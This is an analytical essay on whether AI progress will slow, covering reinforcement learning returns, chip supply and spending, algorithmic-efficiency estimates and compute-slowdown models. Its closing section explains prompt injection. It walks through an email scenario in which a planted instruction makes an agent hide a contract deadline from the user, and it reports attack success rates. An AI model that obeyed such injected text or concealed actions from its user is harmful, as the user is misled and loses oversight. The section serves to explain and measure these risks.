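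Developers could instead spend more on reinforcement learning, which they pay for once per model. The first increases add little to the cost of training, but this approach also becomes expensive as it scales. Suppose reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining. Increasing it tenfold raises total training compute by only 9%. A second tenfold increase raises the new total by 82%, and a third multiplies it by 5.5.

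Ord also thinks that reinforcement learning gives poor returns on compute. OpenAI's charts for o1 suggest that using 100 times as much compute to answer questions raised its score on AIME, a mathematics exam, from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

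### Weak points in the argument

The breakdown of the gains comes from one pair of models, and Ord had to guess that one was the base for the other. The estimate of the returns to reinforcement learning is even weaker. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its o1 charts, so Ord had to infer the rates from a few points. In separate, much smaller experiments, one reinforcement learning method improved more than twice as fast as another when given more compute. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the total cost.

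A bigger problem for the argument is that, by Epoch AI's estimate, the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year. For example, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold over eight months, a rate near the bottom of Epoch AI's range.

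Savings like these could pay for substantial progress. If 100 times as much thinking adds 60 points on AIME, a developer whose costs fall 5 to 10 times a year could gain 21 to 30 points a year without spending more per question. This assumes that the savings apply to frontier capabilities as well as older ones. Epoch AI warns that the savings may look larger on benchmarks than in real work, because small models trained to imitate large ones do unusually well on benchmarks.

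Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that bigger tasks take models more tokens just as they take people more hours. If a model does a one-hour job for $5 and a two-hour job for $10, its cost relative to a human hasn't changed, and its developer can keep moving to longer tasks. The problem Ord describes arises only when the cost rises as a share of what a person would charge. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was sustainable in this sense, but its charts illustrate the point with invented data. Wiblin cites agents that in some cases cost about as much per hour as a software engineer, so at least part of the frontier was nearing the point where AI is no cheaper than a person.

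Reinforcement learning can also make new tasks possible. Older models almost never completed software tasks longer than about 10 minutes, no matter how much thinking time they had. Several researchers made this point to Wiblin after his episode came out. The point weakens any calculation that treats training and thinking time as substitutes.

Ord also forecast a milder slowdown than the mood of late 2025 suggested. In *The Scaling Sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord*, he predicted a slight slowdown in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He thought developers could still increase reinforcement learning about tenfold before it matched pretraining, and then tenfold again. On the o1 figures, that hundredfold increase would add about 33 points on AIME. The steady rise of the index in 2026 is therefore evidence against forecasts of a sharp slowdown that year, but only slightly against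 Ord's.

### After Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and over the winter holidays the company's coding agent, Claude Code, became popular well beyond professional programmers. On the same day in early February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. Both companies claimed their new models had helped build themselves. When 80,000 Hours republished Wiblin's episode that month, he added that the mood had done "a full 180°".

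In January, Wiblin had said he would be "pretty shocked" if AI research became fully automated in 2027. He could imagine it happening in 2028 with surprising breakthroughs, and thought it began to look plausible in 2029 or 2030. The February update gave no new dates. Wiblin thought the calm of October and the new excitement were both probably excessive, and he did not know whether the underlying technology had sped up. Perhaps models had improved steadily and had just become good enough to be worth using in many workplaces, which would make adoption jump without a sudden gain in capability.

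The public index fits that explanation, since it rose at about the same rate in the first half of 2026 as in the year before. The mood is a poor guide to the rate of progress, perhaps because people notice when a model becomes useful to them, which can happen long before or after that rate changes.

Wiblin doubted the pessimistic argument even while presenting it. Developers first expanded pretraining, then training on human feedback, then reasoning, and each time returns fell, they found something new to expand. In February 2026, he saw no single successor to reasoning. He thought it more likely that small improvements in data, algorithms and the software around the models were adding up.

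### How much two false alarms prove

Overall AI progress did not stall in either episode, so neither is an example of a stall and recovery. Both episodes show that reports of a slowdown are weak evidence that overall progress has slowed, even when the reports are accurate about a particular method.

The flat year after GPT-4 is a better candidate for a real stall. Narayanan and colleagues recall that the dominant story in the technology world was then that larger models would lead to AGI and then superintelligence. So people were confident while the index was flat, and they began to talk about a wall after it had started to rise quickly. When the index recovered, it rose faster than its average rate before April 2024, a period that included most of the flat year. But there is no good evidence that developers spent that year absorbing an earlier jump rather than waiting for larger computers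 or better data, so the flat year is weak evidence for or against the absorption view.

Two cases would be a small sample even if both were clear successes. If developers had a 45% chance of finding a new source of progress whenever an old one weakened, they would succeed twice in a row about one time in five. The cases are also not independent, because the same few companies were involved in both and their spending on computing power grew rapidly throughout. A stall that began with a shortage of chips or money could last much longer.

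### Scoring "A Bear Case"

In early March 2025, Thane Ruthenis predicted in *A Bear Case* that no known way of improving large language models would lead to AGI, and that the models would become useful tools with narrow and unpredictable abilities. His forecast is one of the more detailed sceptical ones, and several of its claims are specific enough to check against later events.

| Forecast | Outcome |
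|---|---|
| GPT-5 will improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 | Probably wrong, but narrowly |
| Models will probably beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | Too early; they reached the top of its hardest tier in 2026 |
| Reinforcement learning will not carry over to work that is hard to check | Mostly right in 2025, uncertain since |
| Agents will remain poor at long, complex tasks | Wrong on METR's tasks |
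| Mathematics will probably not be "solved" | Unresolved, but less likely to hold |
| Current methods will not produce AGI | Unresolved |

The GPT-5 forecast is a close call because GPT-4.5 probably scored no more than 137.6 on the index, the best result for a model without reasoning in February 2025. If so, GPT-4.5 gained at most 11 points over GPT-4, and GPT-5 gained at least 12 over GPT-4.5. The difference between those gains is well within the margin of error, but the first took nearly two years and the second less than six months. Ruthenis had also predicted "meaningless benchmark jumps", so he could reject this evidence altogether, which makes the forecast hard to test.

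Ruthenis's forecast about agents was less accurate. He said Claude 3.7 Sonnet fitted his expectations, but a year later Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon about twelve times as long on METR's tasks. He reasonably objected that these tasks are tidier than real work, but that doesn't explain such a large increase on the same kind of task.

Ruthenis's claim about reinforcement learning was better supported. Wiblin reached the same conclusion about 2025, and attributed any later improvement in agents to training on the specific tasks involved. Such training may still produce very capable systems if developers can cover enough tasks, but it requires more work than Ruthenis's opponents had hoped.

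Mathematics matters most to the overall score because Ruthenis wrote that solving it might invalidate his other predictions. A perfect benchmark score doesn't mean that mathematics is solved, but models have also begun to prove new results. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster had predicted in January that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After a run of new theorems, the forecaster decided that the prediction had failed, but on closer inspection the result was more ambiguous. Ruthenis thought AGI would probably not arrive before 2030, so his exception for mathematics may apply before his main forecast comes due.

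### Forecasts moved later, then earlier

Metaculus, a forecasting website, combines many people's predictions of when developers will announce the first general AI system. Wiblin reports that the forecast moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 a year later, which is 28 months later. By late July 2026, it had moved 13 months earlier, to October 2032.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revised its forecasts in the same directions. Its members wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. Co-author Eli Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing. By publication, according to Wiblin, the team expected a superhuman coder about a year and a half later than in the story.

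The AI Futures Project now forecasts an "Automated Coder", which it defines as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. A commenter on the update's LessWrong copy noted that their new dates lay between their original ones and those of late 2025. A later update that year shortened the group's timelines slightly again.

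Some of this movement came from changes to the group's methods, and would have happened even if AI capabilities had developed exactly as the group expected. Its original model left out the growing difficulty of finding further improvements, and correcting that in 2025 pushed its dates back by one to two years. Part of the move to earlier dates in 2026 came from switching to METR's new set of tasks.

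## Can computing power and algorithms keep improving at their past rates?

Training compute probably cannot keep growing at its past rate for much longer, because it has grown faster than the supply of AI chips. Algorithmic progress is harder to judge, because published estimates of yearly improvement range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold, and part of the measured gain may have come from growth in compute. If so, a shortage of chips or money would slow both compute growth and algorithmic progress, and AI progress could fall back to roughly its pace before April 2024.

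### Training runs have outgrown the chip supply

The table gives Epoch AI's November 2026 estimates for the main physical inputs.

| Input | Growth in a year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5-fold | Since 2020 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | About 6-fold | 2023 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | Since 2024 |
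| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49-fold | Since 2023 |

Developers have raised training compute about ten-thousandfold since 2020 by using more chips at once, running them for longer and switching to better ones. Training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year. Chip sales surged in 2023, when developers rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 after ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, and have grown more slowly since.

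If the computing power sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, the total in use eventually grows at about the same rate. If the computing power used for the largest training run grows fivefold a year, its share of the total then doubles every year. Starting from 1% of the world's AI computing power, that share would reach 100% in just under seven years. A single company would reach its limit much sooner, since it also needs chips for experiments and customers. After that, its training compute can grow only as fast as its supply of chips.

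The slowdown may already have started. The fivefold rate is a trend fitted to data since 2020, not a measurement of 2026. Epoch AI writes in its article on software progress that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. Developers may have used the extra chips for work that public estimates largely miss, such as reinforcement learning and generating training data.

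Plans for the largest data centres also point to growth well below fivefold a year. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028, which would be growth of about 2.2-fold a year from November 2026. A developer can spread one training run over several sites, so the size of the largest site limits training compute only loosely.

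### Spending has overtaken cash flow

Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet spent $207 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 83% more than a year earlier. Most of it went on chips and data centres. Their total for the year could reach $740 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, which relays Financial Times reporting.

Of the four companies, only Microsoft still brings in more cash than it spends. In the third quarter of 2025, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left after capital spending. A year later they were $45.2 billion short. The companies' combined market value fell by almost $900 billion after they published these results.

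Borrowing covers a growing part of the gap. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and that Goldman Sachs expects another $400 billion of debt in 2027. The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* (2026) reports that analysts at the rating agency Moody's warn the spending plans could "threaten credit quality", and that a rival agency had already cut Oracle's rating to one notch above junk.

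Lack of money probably won't stop computing power from growing in 2027. LaC News24 cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest cloud companies could spend up to $1,163 billion that year, 57% more than the $740 billion for 2026, though the bank's estimate may cover more companies than the 2026 figure. If each dollar also buys 49% more performance, that budget would pay for about 2.3 times as much new computing power as in 2026, which is close to the current rate of growth. SpaceX, which is expanding the Colossus sites, plans to raise its investment from $88 billion to $278 billion.

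Later years look much harder to finance. To keep new computing power growing 2.5-fold a year while chips improve at their recent pace, companies would have to raise spending about 1.7-fold every year. Starting from Bank of America's upper figure for 2027, spending would reach nearly $2 trillion in 2028 and about $5.5 trillion in 2030. Only a very large rise in AI revenue could support such budgets. The companies also indicated in July that they might slow spending if needed, according to an analyst quoted in NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns*.

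### Memory, buildings and power

In 2026, supply has sometimes limited companies more than money has. Microsoft planned to spend $50 billion in the third quarter but spent $45.2 billion because outside suppliers delivered some computing capacity late. Its finance chief expects the delayed capacity in the first half of 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026).

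The clearest shortage is of memory chips. AI processors need large amounts of fast memory, and manufacturers have shifted production towards it but haven't caught up with demand. The research firm TrendForce expects supply to stay tight through 2027, according to The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*. Techzine's *Quarterly results* (2026) reports that Samsung, which profits from the shortage, expects the gap between supply and demand to widen that year. One of Nvidia's workstation chips cost about $8,565 at its launch in March 2025 and now sells for $16,000.

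Power supply and construction time limit how quickly companies can add computing capacity. The largest AI data centres are approaching a gigawatt, enough power for roughly a million American homes. Epoch AI estimates that a site of that size takes about two years to build, so developers must start by about the end of 2026 to have the capacity at the end of 2028. Epoch AI nonetheless thinks that compute and power can keep growing at their current rates through 2030.

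### Older chips are getting more expensive to rent

Chips normally lose value as better ones appear, but in 2026 rental prices rose even for old models. Renting an H100 cost just under $2 an hour in January and close to $3 in August, according to Silicon Data figures in *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026). Between January and late October, rents rose 160% for the newer H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100, according to data published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

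The exact rise in GPU rents is uncertain, because Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies and indices differ on what they count. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October customers paid $2.74 an hour for an H100 on one index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The direction is clearer, and rents had not collapsed by the end of November, when EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave $9.52 an hour for a B200.

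Rising rents mean that demand outgrew supply even while supply grew 2.5-fold a year. Better models partly explain this, since a chip earns more when the model it runs can do more valuable work. But a laboratory that rents its chips can afford fewer experiments. If the rent for a B200 rises 120%, the same budget pays for less than half as many hours. Epoch AI's figure of a 49% yearly gain in performance per dollar applies to buying chips, not to renting them. Large companies with long-term contracts are better protected from rising rents than small ones.

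### Which limit comes first?

Memory is the first limit on compute growth, according to TrendForce's forecast, but so far it has raised costs without stopping growth. The best available estimate, from Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), is that compute growth will slow substantially around 2029, possibly because of limited investment or factory capacity.

Redwood Research guessed in May 2025 that AI chips used about 15% of chip factory capacity. That leaves room for fewer than three doublings before AI uses all of it and further growth depends on new factories. If AI's use of factories grows 1.7-fold a year, in line with the spending needed above, it reaches 100% in early 2029. Budgets have grown so much since Redwood Research's estimate that money may last longer than it expected, but faster spending would also fill the factories sooner.

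Redwood Research expects AI progress to slow perhaps two or three years after growth in compute does, which would be 2031 or 2032. Benchmark scores could therefore keep rising at the old pace well after growth in chips has fallen, so a steady capability trend would not be good evidence that inputs are still growing as fast as before.

### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Researchers must infer algorithmic efficiency from how well models perform and how much compute went into them, but developers of frontier models rarely publish the compute figures.

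The figure for algorithmic progress that forecasters quote most often is threefold a year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023. The study starts from a formula for a model's prediction error, *L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β, where *N* is the number of adjustable parameters, *D* is the amount of training data, and *E* is the error that scaling cannot remove. It represents better methods as factors that multiply *N* and *D* and grow exponentially with time, and it fits the growth rates to the published results.

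That design has a serious weakness because models with better methods also tend to have more compute, so the data can't easily separate their effects. The formula also treats all laboratories as equally skilled at any given date. Epoch AI gives a 95% interval from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. It also cites an argument by the economist Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the estimate.

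Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate compute from methods by comparing models that differ only in size. They first put 179 models on one capability scale, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed that capability *C* depends on training compute *F* as

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

where *k* is the benefit from more compute and *b* the quality of the methods. Models in Meta's LLaMA families share their methods and data but use different amounts of compute, so a line through one family gives *k*. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

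The estimated gain depends heavily on the model family used. LLaMA 2 alone gives a fourfold gain and LLaMA 3.1 alone gives twentyfold, and the full range runs from no gain to 50-fold. Under the central estimate, better methods would still add about 0.3 units of capability a year if training compute stopped growing, which is about half the frontier's recent overall rate of 0.55 units a year. This assumes that methods would improve just as fast without compute growth.

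### Why the estimates differ so much

The highest estimates measure how quickly the training compute needed to match an old result falls, rather than how quickly the best model improves. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) identified the model that reached a given capability level with the least training compute at each date, and drew a line through those models. The median reduction in compute across many capability levels was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the analyst's own judgement of each level was 60-fold. The paper forecast a reduction of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

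Catching up is easier partly because of distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's abilities using 3% of its training compute. Distillation requires the larger model to be trained first, so it reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities without extending the frontier.

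MIRI's analysis also covers 2023–2025 and counts reasoning training. A reader of the full post, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, objected that later models are more likely to be tuned to benchmarks and to have seen the questions before. The analyst accepted those limitations but considered reasoning a real advance, like the transformer. The comparison leaves out the extra compute a reasoning model uses for each answer.

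Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the performance target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* uses an older study to explain this, one which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier, had fallen 44-fold. Better methods look unimportant when the target is easy, because early models can reach it with a little more compute. If the target is so hard that early models might never reach it at any scale, methods appear to account for nearly all the progress.

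Most of these estimates also count better data as better algorithms. To separate the two, Dwarkesh Patel and Han trained small models with every combination of seven public training recipes and seven public data collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. They report in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) that the change in data over the period had the same effect as multiplying compute by 12, and the change in recipes the same effect as multiplying it by 3.7.

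The gains from better training recipes and better data overlapped. The 2025 recipe with the 2025 data was about 15 times as efficient as the 2019 pair, an improvement of 1.57-fold a year. Multiplying the two separate gains would have given about 44-fold. Patel and Han tested only small models on fairly easy questions, and they expect larger models to benefit less from careful data filtering. They also think new recipes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which a small-scale test cannot detect.

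| Source | Gain in a year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | 1.57-fold | Public recipes and data, small models, 2019–2025 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3-fold | Pretraining, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | Models at the capability frontier |
| Ho and colleagues | 9-fold | Models with the most efficient methods |
| MIRI | 16-fold to 60-fold | Catch-up, 2023–2025, with reasoning training |

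*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three well-known estimates of algorithmic progress between 3-fold and 4-fold a year, but argues that they measure different things, so they don't necessarily confirm each other. One is based on the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, and one is based on the falling price of open models. In Epoch AI's article, Anson Ho, who worked on two of the studies in the table, gives a personal best guess of about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

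The gains that come from better data may be hard to sustain. Most of the collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same archive of web pages, and filtering can improve a fixed archive only so much. Model-generated data may get around this limit, but the experiment didn't test it. Algorithms in the narrow sense also seem to have started contributing more. Beren Millidge, who argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data explains most past gains, points to reinforcement learning methods that work, new model designs and a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model during training).

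### Improvements that need scale to pay off

Slower growth in compute would matter more if new methods work best in large models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, where they tried to reproduce the historical gains by experiment to learn which inventions were responsible. The threefold yearly rate implies that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

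Researchers removed individual improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. Most improvements had cut the compute needed by less than half. Together, the improvements they tested, including the transformer design itself, made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the dominant design before 2017. Including outside estimates for improvements they couldn't test, the total gain was about 76-fold, nearly 300 times smaller than the gain they were trying to explain.

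They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. Error fell as a power of compute in both designs, but faster in transformers. Because the exponents differ, the compute saved by switching from LSTMs to transformers grows with scale, which is why the transformer's advantage grows in the figures that Epoch AI cites. By contrast, a modern transformer's advantage over a version without the improvements made since 2017 was about the same at every size.

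A second improvement whose benefit grows with scale is a better division of compute between larger models and more data. In 2020 a group led by Jared Kaplan advised developers to put most additional compute into larger models. In 2022 the "Chinchilla" study found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Following the earlier advice wasted little compute on small models but more and more as models grew.

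Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to about 10^22 operations, the compute of 2023 models. At that scale, the switch from LSTMs to transformers improved efficiency 352-fold, the Chinchilla correction 3.7-fold and everything else 2.6-fold. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The first two gains depend on scale, and together they account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms.

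On this account, a developer can appear to make algorithmic progress without inventing anything. If it trains ever larger transformers of one modern type, their advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold. A steady rate of improvement relative to a model from 2012 is therefore weak evidence that researchers are still finding new ideas.

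If compute grew more slowly, developers would get less additional benefit from the methods they already have. They would also find it harder to recognise good new methods, because an improvement that helps only at large scale can look mediocre in a small test. Conversely, Epoch AI cites an OpenAI researcher who said that many ideas look good in small experiments and then fail in large ones.

The evidence for scale dependence is suggestive but limited. The largest extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, the tests provided little evidence about data, and the study ends in 2023, before reasoning models. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), gives a different history, attributing efficiency gains largely to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. Methods that need scale also don't easily explain the past year's gains, which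 Epoch AI suspects came largely from better data.

### A model of a compute slowdown

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what slower growth in compute would do to METR's time horizon. In their model, *Y* is the 50% horizon, *C* is training compute, *E* is the compute that researchers use for experiments and *A* is algorithmic efficiency. There are two equations:

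*Y* = *F*(*AC*)

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) · *E*^λ

In the first, the horizon is a function of effective compute. In the second, experiments produce better algorithms. λ sets how much additional experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve.

Dividing the second equation by *A* gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which is proportional to *E*^λ/*A*^β. It can stay constant only if the top and bottom of that fraction grow equally fast, and so in the long run

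growth of *A* = (λ/β) × growth of *E*

where growth means the yearly change in the logarithm. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that efficiency approaches this path within months. They also assume that training and experiments each take a constant share of research compute. The growth of the horizon is then

growth of *Y* = *s* × (1 + λ/β) × growth of (*E* + *C*)

where *s* is the percentage increase in the horizon from 1% more training compute with the same algorithms. If *s* is constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

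The main evidence for a constant *s* is historical. Between 2019 and 2025, horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates, which the model can reproduce only if *s* is constant too. The researchers also compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation in horizons within each group, or 95% after they corrected for how each model's compute was split between size and data. Returns leveled off somewhat for the largest models, and the researchers don't consider the result decisive.

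One forecast combines estimates of OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025, reconstructed from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, with OpenAI's own 2025 spending projections. In those projections, compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. The 50% horizon would then reach one month in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute continued on its old trend. At 80% reliability the delay would be seven years, because the 80% horizon is shorter to begin with and more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown.

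The forecast excludes a feedback loop in which AI systems improve algorithms without needing more compute. The second equation has no term for researchers, human or artificial, so extra research labour can't speed up progress. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add labour as a second input. With labour included, slower compute growth delays progress less, unless the research workforce also grows more slowly.

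### If compute growth falls from 5-fold to 2.5-fold

Suppose growth in training compute slows from fivefold a year to 2.5-fold, the rate at which chip sales are growing. If algorithms have been improving threefold a year, effective compute was growing 15-fold a year before the slowdown. Genewein and colleagues use a lower estimate of about 10-fold, partly because they start from growth in hardware and investment.

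If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, effective compute will grow 7.5-fold a year, down from 15-fold. Capability scores rise with the logarithm of effective compute, so they would rise 26% more slowly than before. If algorithms slow in proportion to compute, as in Whitfill and colleagues' model, they will improve only about 1.9-fold a year. Effective compute would then grow 4.7-fold a year, and capability scores would rise 43% more slowly than before.

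| Scenario | Effective compute in a year | ECI points a year | Doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past trend | 15-fold | 14 | 131 days |
| Slower compute, same algorithmic progress | 7.5-fold | 10.4 | 176 days |
| Slower compute and slower algorithmic progress | 4.7-fold | 8.0 | 230 days |

The last two columns apply the same percentage cuts to the current pace of the public index and to METR's doubling time since 2023. In the third scenario, progress returns almost exactly to its pace before April 2024, about 8 points a year on the index and a doubling of the horizon every seven months. A shortage of chips could therefore produce the return to the historical rate that the absorption view predicts, even if no one pauses to fix faults.

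The close match is a coincidence, because the earlier rate occurred while compute was growing fivefold. The size of the slowdown also depends on how fast algorithms improve, which is disputed. If better methods and data bring a 10-fold gain each year regardless of compute, the same change in compute growth slows progress by only 18%. If they bring a 2.1-fold gain, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate, progress slows by 29%. If algorithmic progress instead slows in proportion to compute growth, overall progress slows by 43%, whatever rate algorithms started from.

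### How the model has held up since

Recent progress doesn't fit very well with the central claim of Whitfill and colleagues' model, that the horizon grows in proportion to compute. If that claim is right, a lasting speedup in capabilities requires a lasting speedup in compute growth. Capabilities sped up in 2024, but Epoch AI's fitted trend for training compute has no matching change, and growth in chip sales fell from 6-fold to 2.5-fold.

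The model can be defended in two ways. OpenAI and its rivals may have increased their total research compute faster than published training runs suggest, especially for reinforcement learning. Or reasoning may have been a rare algorithmic improvement that temporarily pushed progress above its long-run path, in which case the growth rate should eventually fall back towards that of compute. METR's finding that extra compute did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration counts against the first defence, at least for that company.

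Recent price increases also cast doubt on the assumption that computing will keep getting cheaper. Whitfill and colleagues convert OpenAI's planned spending into compute by assuming that the amount each dollar buys will keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate. Buyers of new chips may still see such gains, but renters paid more in 2026 for the same hardware. If that continues, OpenAI's projected budget will buy less compute than they forecast, and the slowdown will be deeper.

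Progress since the forecast has more than offset this so far. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, and a working month is about 167 hours, or 3.8 doublings longer. At the old pace of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would reach a month in spring 2028, about a year earlier than on the path where compute never slows. If the model's horizon was actually 5 hours, near the bottom of its plausible range, the date would be early 2029. Even if the pace immediately fell 43% below the old one, the horizon would grow from 12 hours to a month by about the end of 2029.

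2033 therefore looks too late, unless growth in compute slows much more sharply than in the example. The claim that progress in capabilities slows in proportion to growth in compute could still be correct. OpenAI projects that growth in compute won't slow until about 2028, so we can use data from 2026 to test the model's assumptions but not yet its main prediction.

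## Do unsolved problems such as prompt injection slow progress?

Unsolved faults have restricted what AI products can safely do, but there is little sign so far that they have slowed AI research. Prompt injection is the best-documented example. It was named in 2022 and nobody has found a complete fix, but models have kept improving. The absorption view is right only if faults appear faster than developers fix them, and the fixes take enough people, money or computing power away from research to slow it.

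### Instructions and data in one stream of text

A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and any documents it looks up as a single sequence of tokens, and predicts what should come next.

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to check for urgent email. The assistant opens the inbox, and the text of every message joins the user's request in the model's input. One message looks like an advertisement but also contains an instruction to mark a reminder about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A human secretary would know that an advertiser has no authority to give that order, but the model may follow it, and the user then gets a summary with no sign that anything is missing. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes this scenario among its tests.

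Databases once had a similar problem. Websites send commands to their databases in a language called SQL. If a site pastes a visitor's text straight into a command, the database may run part of that text as a command. The fix is to write the command first and leave a gap for the visitor's text, so that the database treats anything in the gap as data.

A language model has no such gap between instructions and data, as David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). Developers can label an email as untrusted and train the model to ignore instructions inside it, but the label is just more text, and the training only makes the model less likely to follow them.

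He concludes that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. He advises developers to limit the damage a fooled model can do, and to consider not using a language model where the remaining risk is too high. Two weeks later, OpenAI reached a similar view about ChatGPT Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Both statements could be true even if attacks became very rare.

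### How often attacks succeed

Gray Swan, a security company, ran a public prompt injection competition sponsored by AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. Some agents used tools such as email, some wrote code, and some operated a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user.

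Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The overall rate was 3.2%. More capable models were only slightly more robust, if at all. Unlike most real attackers, the contestants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for. The researchers therefore treat their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, not an estimate of how often attacks succeed in ordinary use.

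Those models date from 2025. Newer figures come mostly from system cards, which are developers' reports on a model's abilities and risks. In the table below, the Claude Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat. The rest come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, which the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

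| Model | Test | Success in one attempt | Success within several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10, 63% in 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan IPI benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan IPI benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 |
| Meta's Muse Spark | Gray Swan IPI benchmark | n/a | 16.5% in 15 |
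| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan IPI benchmark | n/a | 20.0% in 15 |

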